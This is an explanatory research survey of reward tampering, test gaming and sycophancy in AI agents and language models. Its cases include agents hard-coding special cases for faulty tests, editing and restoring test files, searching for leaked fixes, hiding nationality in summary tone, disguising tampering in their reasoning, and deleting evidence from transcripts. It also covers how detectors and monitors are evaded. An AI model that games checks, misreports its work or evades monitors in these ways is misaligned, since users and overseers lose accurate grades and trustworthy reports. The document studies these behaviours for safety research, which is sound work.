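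The advance checks could not have revealed this, because the agents in them had not been learning from the detector's output. The new agent earned a high reward for any movement that raised the reading without setting off the detector, so training favoured the kinds of tampering that the detector missed. The detector stopped being an independent measure of tampering once the agent's reward depended on it. The ordinary agents varied so much between runs that the rise from 78 to 84 percent is not evidence that the penalty made tampering worse.

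The new agent took longer to start tampering than the ordinary agent. Developers who looked only at early training might have concluded that the detector worked. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, or combining it with a training method that does not reward tampering that the detector misses. If developers keep retraining until a model passes the release test, they may likewise select a model whose tampering the detector misses.

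### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato and colleagues' own solution trains the agent on a supervisor's approval ratings, which measure how good each action is once its later consequences are taken into account. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest approval, without adding up future rewards. This kind of training is called myopic, or short-sighted, and it gives an agent no reason to cross the room now so that it can move a block later.

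Myopic training greatly reduced tampering but did not end it. Tampering fell to 26 percent of episodes with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and to 18 percent with policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly. The agents mostly gathered apples as intended, but when gathering an apple put them right beside a block, they picked up the block because that raised the reading immediately.

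Decoupled approval is meant to remove this remaining gain. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an action from the policy, and the agent carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy, to use as the query.
3. The supervisor rates the query, and the software records the rating with the blocks.
4. The algorithm reads the rating from the blocks, which the agent may have moved.
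5. It uses the reading to change how likely the policy is to choose the queried action. The action the agent actually took gets no credit or blame.

Independent draws have much the same effect as having a person rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out. An act of tampering cannot improve its own rating if the rating comes first. With independent draws, however, the agent does not have to wait for the rating before acting.

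Suppose an agent can only work or tamper. The supervisor gives work an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever rating the blocks record.

| Action taken | Recorded rating if the query is "work" | Recorded rating if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training always asks about the action the agent has just taken. It therefore sees 1 for work and 5 for tampering, and the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, all four combinations occur. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average recorded ratings are

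$$\text{work: } (1-p)\times 1 + p\times 6 = 1+5p, \qquad \text{tampering: } (1-p)\times 0 + p\times 5 = 5p.$$

Work averages 1 more than tampering, whatever $p$ is. Even an agent that tampers 90 percent of the time would see averages of 5.5 for work and 4.5 for tampering, so it would learn to work.

The general proof for policy gradients is short. Each update multiplies the recorded rating by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, which is the direction that makes the query $k$ more likely in state $s$ when the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$. If tampering adds an amount $c$ to the rating $\delta(s,k)$, the average update is

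$$E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + E[c]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term can be split into a product because $c$ depends on the action taken, and the algorithm drew the query independently of that action. The second factor in the product is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

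The probabilities always add up to 1, so a bonus that goes equally to every query leaves the average update the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. A single update can still reinforce tampering, as the 5 in the table would, but these errors cancel over many updates.

Q-learning needs one more correction because the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more often and also asks for ratings of tampering more often. Ratings of tampering therefore tend to arrive when tampering has inflated the recorded ratings, which makes tampering look better than it is. The correction makes an update larger when its query was less likely.

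Uesato and colleagues tested this on a problem like the one in the table, with a bonus of 10 instead of 5, and ran each method 100 times from random starting values. With the correction, Q-learning favoured work on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 of the runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. The uncorrected algorithm treated a correlation as an effect, as Ashton's dog did. The query has no causal effect on the corruption, so a causal diagram that left out the changing policy would not reveal the problem.

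### Results, and what the proof assumes

The table compares the agents on the Unlock Door task. All except the one with secure reward read their feedback from the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with detector penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
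| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

With policy gradients, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of the agent with secure reward. With Q-learning, twice as much tampering remained, and omitting the correction raised the rate from 12 to 19 percent. The supervisor did not try to rate tampering low, so the reduction did not depend on anyone recognising it.

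These are averages over two training runs per method. The approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3 percent between runs, so chance probably does not explain the gaps between these agents. But two runs on one task are weak evidence about other tasks.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the query. Decoupled approval relies on this because a constant shift doesn't change how ratings rank. A Chinese city that subtracted five points from every day's pollution index would likewise still have ranked its days correctly. If tampering instead adds 5 only to ratings of tampering, the average recorded rating is 1 for work and $5p$ for tampering, where $p$ is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. Tampering then has the higher average rating whenever $p$ is more than a fifth.

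Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them. The researchers suspect that decoupled approval can still work if these actions are rare enough, which fits the example, but they have not proved it. Other kinds of corruption leave nothing to learn from. For instance, if the blocks always showed the same number, no algorithm could recover the supervisor's ratings.

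The researchers accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It does not strictly hold in REALab either, so the proof does not fully cover their experiment.

The experiment also depended on an unusually good supervisor. The approval ratings came from the neural network of the agent with secure reward, which had already learned the task. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, and do so often, because training took roughly 100 million steps.

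### A model that sets its own exam

The REALab agents were neural networks trained from scratch to collect apples. In 2025, *MONA* extended the approach to language models. It keeps the myopic training and the far-sighted approval but does not use independent queries. It is designed to prevent cheating that takes at least two steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

In one of its environments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. Another model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score depends mainly on how many of the tests it passes. This is self-reporting, because Gemini writes the tests used to score its own program.

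The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Ordinary training gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later score, and MONA did not. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same correct test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program could not sort, but it passed the tests by returning the list unchanged.

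The model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set that it had not written. This held across ten runs of each method. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because otherwise it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes only one step. For example, the model could still hard-code the answers to the tests when it writes its program. The researchers argue that such cheating is usually easier to detect, but how well this works depends on dividing the task into steps small enough to judge.

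### Nationality in the tone of a summary

In another environment, the model summarises a loan application and then decides, from the summary alone, whether to accept it. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predict it 70 percent of the time. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

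The model with ordinary training scored above the 0.4 limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA stayed close to the limit and did not respond to the change.

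An accident in one experiment suggests that this agent did not learn to evade a detector. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think it was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. The experiment shows that training can produce a hidden signal, but it is weaker evidence than REALab that a penalty teaches an agent to hide.

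The researchers also built an auction environment, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, even with ordinary training. The researchers, who report this in an appendix, blame the learning setup. The result shows that an incentive to cheat over several steps does not always produce an agent that cheats.

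### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is the MONA environment closest to REALab. It is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can keep the episode going and score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera, which is input tampering.

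The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. It learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step. They also started one agent from a policy that always cheated. Training with MONA stopped the cheating, so the method can remove this behaviour as well as prevent an agent from discovering it.

In these experiments, approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. The researchers added random errors to this approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which it performed strongly and did not cheat.

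Letting approval depend on real outcomes is riskier. In the loan environment, a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer learning, made each decision, and the researchers used the result as the approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

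Under that rule, a move that would have worked gets no approval if the overseer does not understand it. The researchers therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems and advise closer monitoring first. They expect MONA to be more useful when agents become too capable for people to detect their cheating reliably.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. It first used MONA's released data to quantify the original comparison. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. These figures come from the original runs, so they are a check on the published result, not an independent replication.

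Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other that it belonged to cheating. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

The absence of cheating may mean very little, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has few chances to push in a second. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agents more competent or teach them to block the camera.

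## Tests of coding agents that can reach their own checks

Coding agents do work that people pay for, unlike Heath's agents, which pushed boxes around a grid of sixteen squares. The tools coding agents need for this work also let them interfere with the checks on it. The language model in a coding agent issues requests to read a file, edit it or run a program. Other software carries out each request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits its work.

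### How a coding agent gets its grade

Developers often build a task from a bug that somebody has already fixed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen team, which makes Alibaba's language models, does this. The team takes an accepted change to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the repository, which holds the project's files and their history, to its state before the fix. The agent gets this old version and a description of the problem. A script later runs the tests on the agent's work and returns a pass or a fail. That result is the reward in training, while a benchmark score is the share of tasks passed.

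An agent can read and run visible tests while it works, but hidden tests run only after it has finished. Hiding the tests makes it harder for the agent to edit them or write code that works only for those tests. The test runner, the program that runs the tests and reports the results, still has to execute the agent's code, and that code may interfere with the runner.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack to look for weaknesses of this kind. One is in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of problems from GitHub. SWE-bench runs its tests in a container, an isolated environment that also holds the files the agent submitted. It restores the official test files first but leaves other files in place, and some of these can change the results that the test runner reports. The grader accepts the reported results anyway.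 This resembles self-reporting, even though the agent never writes the score itself.

BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of them, it got close to a perfect score without solving any tasks. These results do not show how often ordinary agents cheat, because BenchJack was designed to find ways to score well without doing the tasks.

Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, remained highly vulnerable. The four benchmarks that improved most had stronger separation between the agent and the grader. After up to three rounds of repair, fewer than 10 percent of their tasks were vulnerable.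 In two of the four, BenchJack could not find another exploit, though a different attacker might.

### Three kinds of false pass

An agent can get a false pass by tampering with the tests or the software that runs them, or by hard-coding answers to the tests. It can also find and copy somebody else's solution.

Copying a fix is harder to classify. The original tests run on the code the agent submitted, and the code may well be correct. But the pass no longer shows that the agent could solve the problem, much as scores in Texarkana stopped showing what pupils knew once contractors had taught them the test items. This would mislead someone comparing two agents, though someone who just wants the bug fixed may be happy with the copied fix.

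The Qwen team reviewed runs by its model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks and counted these behaviours separately. Overall, 60 percent of runs passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
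| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

These are suspicious behaviours rather than confirmed cheats. Programmers often have good reasons to search a project's history, for example.

Runs with tampering passed less often than average. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it, and *The Verification Horizon* takes the low pass rates as a sign that these measures worked. But agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck, in which case those runs would have failed more often anyway. Runs that retrieved a solution passed 12 percentage points more often than average. Since a pass earns reward, training would tend to reinforce retrieving solutions.

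### Tasks with no honest solution

It is often hard to tell whether a coding agent passed its tests without cheating. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released in 2025, avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while one of the tests requires 2 + 2 to equal 5.

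To see why this matters for benchmark scores, suppose an agent honestly solves a share $s$ of the tasks and cheats successfully on a share $c$ of the rest. Its recorded score is

$$s + (1-s)c.$$

An agent with $s=0.6$ and $c=0.1$ scores $0.6+0.4\times0.1=0.64$. A weaker agent with $s=0.5$ and $c=0.7$ scores higher, at $0.5+0.5\times0.7=0.85$. It would match the first agent with a cheating rate of only 0.28. Cheating could reverse rankings in the same way on any measure built on pass rates, including the time horizons estimated by the evaluation organisation METR.

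On an impossible task $s$ is 0, so the recorded score is $c$. Using this value of $c$ to correct an ordinary benchmark score also requires assuming that the agent cheats as often on tasks that are solvable but too hard for it as on impossible ones, and that it doesn't cheat on tasks it could have solved.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on the ImpossibleBench tasks that ask for a single function. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, while a program outside the sandbox recorded every command. In half of the impossible tasks, one test required a wrong answer, and in the rest, two tests contradicted each other.

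Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 21.7 percent. Opus 5.5, a stronger model, passed 2.8 percent, and Haiku 5.5, a weaker one, passed 1.7 percent. All these passes were on tasks with a single wrong answer, of which Sonnet passed 43 percent. Including later runs in which Ghosh warned the models that a reviewer would read their work, the models cheated 55 times. Each time, the final program contained a special case written to satisfy the faulty test.

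The agents could have edited the tests instead, because they had permission to change the test file and Ghosh's grader ran whatever version they left behind. Editing would have worked even on the contradictory tasks, where a single special case cannot work because the tests require two different outputs for the same input. But no model passed any of those tasks. At least in their finished work, these models gamed the tests without tampering with them.

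However, the record of commands shows that in three runs Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the file. The final files showed no trace of the edit. Sonnet may only have been checking whether the rest of its program worked, and the official grade did not depend on the edited version.

According to Ghosh's summary, ImpossibleBench found that other models modified tests and changed how the program compares two values. Models passed impossible tasks especially often when they had a whole repository to work in. The absence of tampering in Ghosh's results may therefore reflect the short tasks, the particular models, or both.

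Half of the cheats had happened by the model's fourth turn, and in 16 of the 55, the special case was already in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any tests. A long series of failures did not make cheating more likely. Ghosh did this analysis after seeing the data, but it is evidence against the idea that Sonnet cheated only once it had run out of honest options. In many cases it seems to have read the faulty test and written code to fit it.

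### Searching for somebody else's answer

An agent can copy a solution only if one is available, so researchers study copying differently. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The sandbox had no internet connection, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code. Each model tried each task three times. The models could read files but not change them, so they could not have edited any tests.

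Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged behaviour was on a task about a build failure, where Gui accepts that inspecting the installed software was ordinary engineering. Some models looked for later changes in the repository's history, and some also inspected the raw storage where deleted versions can survive. Others searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. At least one model tried to find the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks.

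In one run, a DeepSeek model guessed that it was in a benchmark and reasoned that the fix might still be somewhere in the files. It searched the files and tried the internet, found nothing, and went back to planning its own fix. Unlike Sonnet's special cases, these searches usually began after honest work had stalled. This may be because a model can spot an impossible test just by reading it, but has to work on a hard bug for a while before it can tell that it is stuck.

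Gui's count is generous because it puts listing the machine's installed libraries in the most serious category, though an engineer might do that for good reasons. Gui also argues that the models learned to search because their training environments leaked answers. This is plausible, since the Qwen runs that retrieved a solution did better than average. But Gui did not examine how any of these models were trained, and they might have learned to search from human programmers, who often check whether someone has already fixed a bug.

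*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents across ten kinds of work, one of which was fixing repositories. Most of the tasks included a clue that led to a forbidden answer, such as a log file naming another candidate's submission. In these tasks, an agent was counted as cheating only if it opened the answer. For the repository tasks, the researchers left the project's history and GitHub available and told the agent that the task was a job interview. A language model then judged whether the agent had deliberately looked for an existing fix, used one, or tampered with the evaluation.

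| Agent | All ten kinds of work | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

The overall cheating rates, from 11.2 to 77.9 percent, are a poor guide to how often agents cheat on coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol, for example, cheated in most of the other categories but never on the repository tasks. The repository results come from about 20 tasks per agent, so one task changes an agent's rate by about five percentage points. A task counted as cheating if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt.

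The repository column also cannot be compared directly with Ghosh's rates, so Sonnet's 21.7 percent and Kimi's 53 percent measure different behaviors. The column combines searching for answers with tampering and does not count special cases, which account for all of Ghosh's cheats.

### How much depends on the wording

Phan and colleagues object that an impossible task may not make clear what the user wants. If a test is plainly wrong, correcting it and telling the user could be the most helpful thing to do. In Ghosh's pilot study, for example, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, edited a contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and then claimed to be done. It disclosed the edit every time, for instance by saying that it had fixed a typo. When Ghosh prohibited editing and asked the model to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs.

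This defence is weaker for Sonnet, which left the faulty test alone and wrote a program that was wrong for one input. The agents' reports suggest that they did not simply treat the tests as the final word on what the user wanted, though an agent might reasonably do so. When Ghosh asked for a report, they described what they had done as a special case, and one said that its program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

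CheatBench tries to avoid the ambiguity by using tasks that look solvable, but honest work could not have succeeded on several of them either. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and the checker for a protein-design task accepts only sequences that the researchers had planted. Agents on these tasks were repeatedly told that their honest answers were wrong, so they may have cheated more often than they would have with a fair checker.

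Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess task from another study. When they told the agent that the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess programs, GPT-6 Astra asked a chess engine for help in 90 percent of games and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 30 percent. When they replaced the mention of the best chess programs with "other players", the rates fell to 15 percent and zero. Each condition had only 20 games, but the differences are large.

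The wording of a prompt can reverse the ranking of models. With the original prompts, Muse Spark's cheating rate averaged 37 percent across the ten categories, Fable's 46 percent and Astra's 47 percent. After the researchers added an instruction to "submit your own work", Astra's rate fell to 4 percent, Fable's to 16 percent and Muse's to 22 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more with that instruction, but less when told "Don't cheat!" The software around the model also affects the rate. Muse averaged 42 percent with its own company's software and 97 percent with a general-purpose alternative.

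A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and we cannot simply insert it into the formula for a different benchmark. Phan and colleagues argue that tests with explicit bans in their prompts may understate cheating in ordinary use, where people rarely list everything an agent must not do.

Ghosh tested several one-sentence additions with Sonnet on the same 60 impossible tasks.

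| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

Sonnet passed about as many of the ordinary, solvable tasks as before, but the study had only 30 of those tasks, too few to detect anything but a large drop. Gujarat's auditors also became more accurate when they knew that someone might repeat their measurements, but the risk of being caught can't fully explain Sonnet's improvement, because the most effective sentence didn't mention an observer. That sentence may have worked by making clear what the user wanted.

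Sonnet might have moved its cheating somewhere private if it had feared being caught, so Ghosh gave it an extra tool and falsely told it that nobody would record or review what it did there. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 with the notice but no private tool, and 24 without any notice. It wrote none of the four cheats with the private tool. The experiment could reliably have detected a return to the rate without any notice, but it had only a 41 percent chance of detecting a rise half that large.

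Agents that suspect a test do not necessarily behave better. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 75 percent of the runs in which they said that someone might be testing their honesty, and in 62 percent of the other runs. This difference doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, because an agent that explores widely is more likely both to find the planted clue and to realise that somebody planted it.

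Longer instructions can also help. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found that a list of principles against cheating worked well for a Qwen model on ImpossibleBench tasks. They expect such instructions to become less effective over long sessions, as the model's memory of them gets compressed or other agents give it conflicting ones.

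### What stricter graders change

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders on the same programs. The leaky grader used an ordinary test runner that loaded whatever files the agent had written. The strict grader called the agent's function directly in a separate process and compared its outputs with the right answers as plain text, which blocked three known ways of interfering with the runner.

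The researchers trained four small models on programming problems and rewarded them based on the leaky grader's results. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the three methods. During training, the leaky pass rate rose while the strict pass rate stayed close to zero, so the agents seemed to be improving when they had learned almost nothing about solving the problems.

Instructions that prohibited the methods delayed and reduced the tampering but did not prevent it. Sonnet almost stopped cheating when Ghosh told it not to, but Ghosh was not rewarding it for successful cheats. An instruction may lose its effect if training keeps rewarding the agent for ignoring it.

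The models also tampered when the instructions did not mention it, after Hu and colleagues had trained them on invented documents about the test software. The researchers had taught the models how to tamper and then rewarded them for it, which helps to explain why tampering dominated in this study and was absent from the Claude models' finished work.

The two Qwen models still passed some of the strict grader's tests, mainly by writing the known answers into their programs. These answers remained correct because the strict grader used the same inputs as the leaky one. Protecting the test runner stops tampering, but stopping this kind of gaming requires inputs that the agent has not seen.

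Hu and colleagues used the strict grader only to audit the results, so their experiment does not show what would happen if the strict grader supplied the reward. The Qwen team did change the reward, penalising runs that matched a list of known shortcuts, especially ways of finding the original fix. A monitor examined each run's commands, file edits and internet use during training, and the team regularly looked for new shortcuts to add to the list.

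On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the unmonitored model passed 40.2 percent of tasks cleanly and another 28.6 percent with a suspected shortcut, for a recorded score of 68.8 percent. The model trained with the monitor passed 60.5 percent cleanly and 0.6 percent with a suspected shortcut, for a recorded score of 61.1 percent. Judged by recorded score alone, the unmonitored model looks better by almost 8 points, even though its clean score was about 20 points lower.

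The size of this improvement is uncertain because the monitor that shaped the training also classified which passes were clean. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment with blocks, an agent trained against a detector learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. The Qwen team's repeated updates make undetected tampering less likely, but a separate audit by people or a different monitor would be better evidence.

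Ghosh compared two ways of detecting cheating after the fact. Fixed rules, such as checking whether the test files had changed, caught 27 of the 55 cheats. A language model that read the record of each run caught all 55, but it also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, mostly for attempts to download software or for adapting a program to fit a faulty test. The language model came from the same family as the agents, and the cheats were all fairly obvious, so it might do worse with other agents or subtler cheats.

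A reader of this kind depends on an accurate transcript, but many companies store the transcript on the machine where the agent works. Ghosh showed the risk using a scripted agent that stole a password and then deleted the evidence from its transcript. A simple keyword checker found nothing in the edited transcript, while the record kept outside the sandbox still contained the theft. When Ghosh gave Sonnet the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never changed the transcript. It never looked at the file either, so the runs are little evidence of what it would do if it noticed the opportunity.

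A weak grader can also affect agents that were not trained with it. Hu and colleagues took programs that had passed the leaky grader, many of them by tampering, and showed them to other models as examples from a teammate. After seeing ten such programs from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 tampered in 85 percent of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. Having the coder or a separate model review the code reduced the number of tampering programs, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

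### What agents tell the user

At the end of each run, Ghosh told the agent to write a report for the user covering what it had changed, why, and "anything they should know". All 55 reports from runs in which the agent cheated named the special case, and a language model that read only the reports could identify every cheat.

Without that request, the agents rarely mentioned their special cases. Sonnet mentioned its special case in none of 47 cheats, Opus in none of 5, and Haiku in 2 of 3. This is not clear evidence of concealment, because Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no messages to the user while they worked, and the run ended once the tests passed. But a user who saw only the passing tests would still have been misled.

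The request for a report encouraged the agent to be honest, and an agent might be less open with a user it was trying to please. In 5 of the 40 runs with an editable transcript, Sonnet wrote a report saying that the tests passed when it had not yet run them. The tests then failed in all five runs, and Sonnet corrected each report before finishing.

The agents that Hu and colleagues had trained to tamper were much less open. The researchers had another model read the reasoning that came with each tampered program. The reasoning hid the tampering or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for the other two, although the researchers had not rewarded concealment. One of the Qwen models could still recognise the three methods as cheating when asked about them in general, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

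## Training experiments in which people supply the score

Developers can fix a weak test or move it out of a coding agent's reach. But no program can test whether advice about a marriage is good, so developers ask people to judge a model's answers and turn their judgments into a reward. These judgments are harder to correct than a test, and the model can influence them through what it says.

### From approval to reward

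The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices, so that the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ it gives two answers predict how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Finally, a training algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

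This last step can turn a slight preference into something the model does almost every time. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of answer $A$ over answer $B$ by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 60 percent of the time, and the original model gives each equally often. The scores then differ by about 0.405. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the flattering answer 98 percent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions that connect preference data to a bias in the reward, and that bias to a change in behaviour.

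Real preference data have such a tilt. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in Anthropic's data, and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users instead of telling the truth.

Companies can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Either way, the person is the evaluator and therefore part of the reward process. An agent that influences this person is acting through the causal path that Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering.

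### What people reward

Researchers can measure what people approve of without training a model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of cases on average.

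The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some received answers that took their side, and others did not. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and were more willing to use it again.

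In the written disputes, the alternative to flattery was an answer that agreed with the Reddit majority that the person was wrong. The 9 percent in those disputes therefore measures how much people preferred agreement to contradiction. Their preference for flattery over a neutral answer might be smaller.

More recent studies suggest that flattery stops raising ratings once it becomes obvious. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Rated quality rose from critical to neutral or affirmative answers, then fell once the answers became sycophantic. In most conditions, people also found the most flattering answers less warm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" AI lower on respect than the ordinary version and two sycophantic versions. An agent trained on ratings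 like these would gain by withholding criticism, but might gain nothing from open flattery. Training can still produce too much flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

In the 2026 studies, researchers set how flattering the AI would be, so the results show what people reward, not how companies' latest models behave. Cheng and colleagues tested deployed models and found that flattery was still common in 2025. It remains unclear how much of it comes from human feedback and how much from the text that models learn from before receiving that feedback.

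### Judging against the clock

A person may recognize flattery even while agreeing with it, but a wrong answer that sounds right is harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how a reward model scores it.

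In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. For 250 problems, each group judged work from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

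The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. A general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and a specialised one had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

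| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specialised reward model, the readers did worse than chance.

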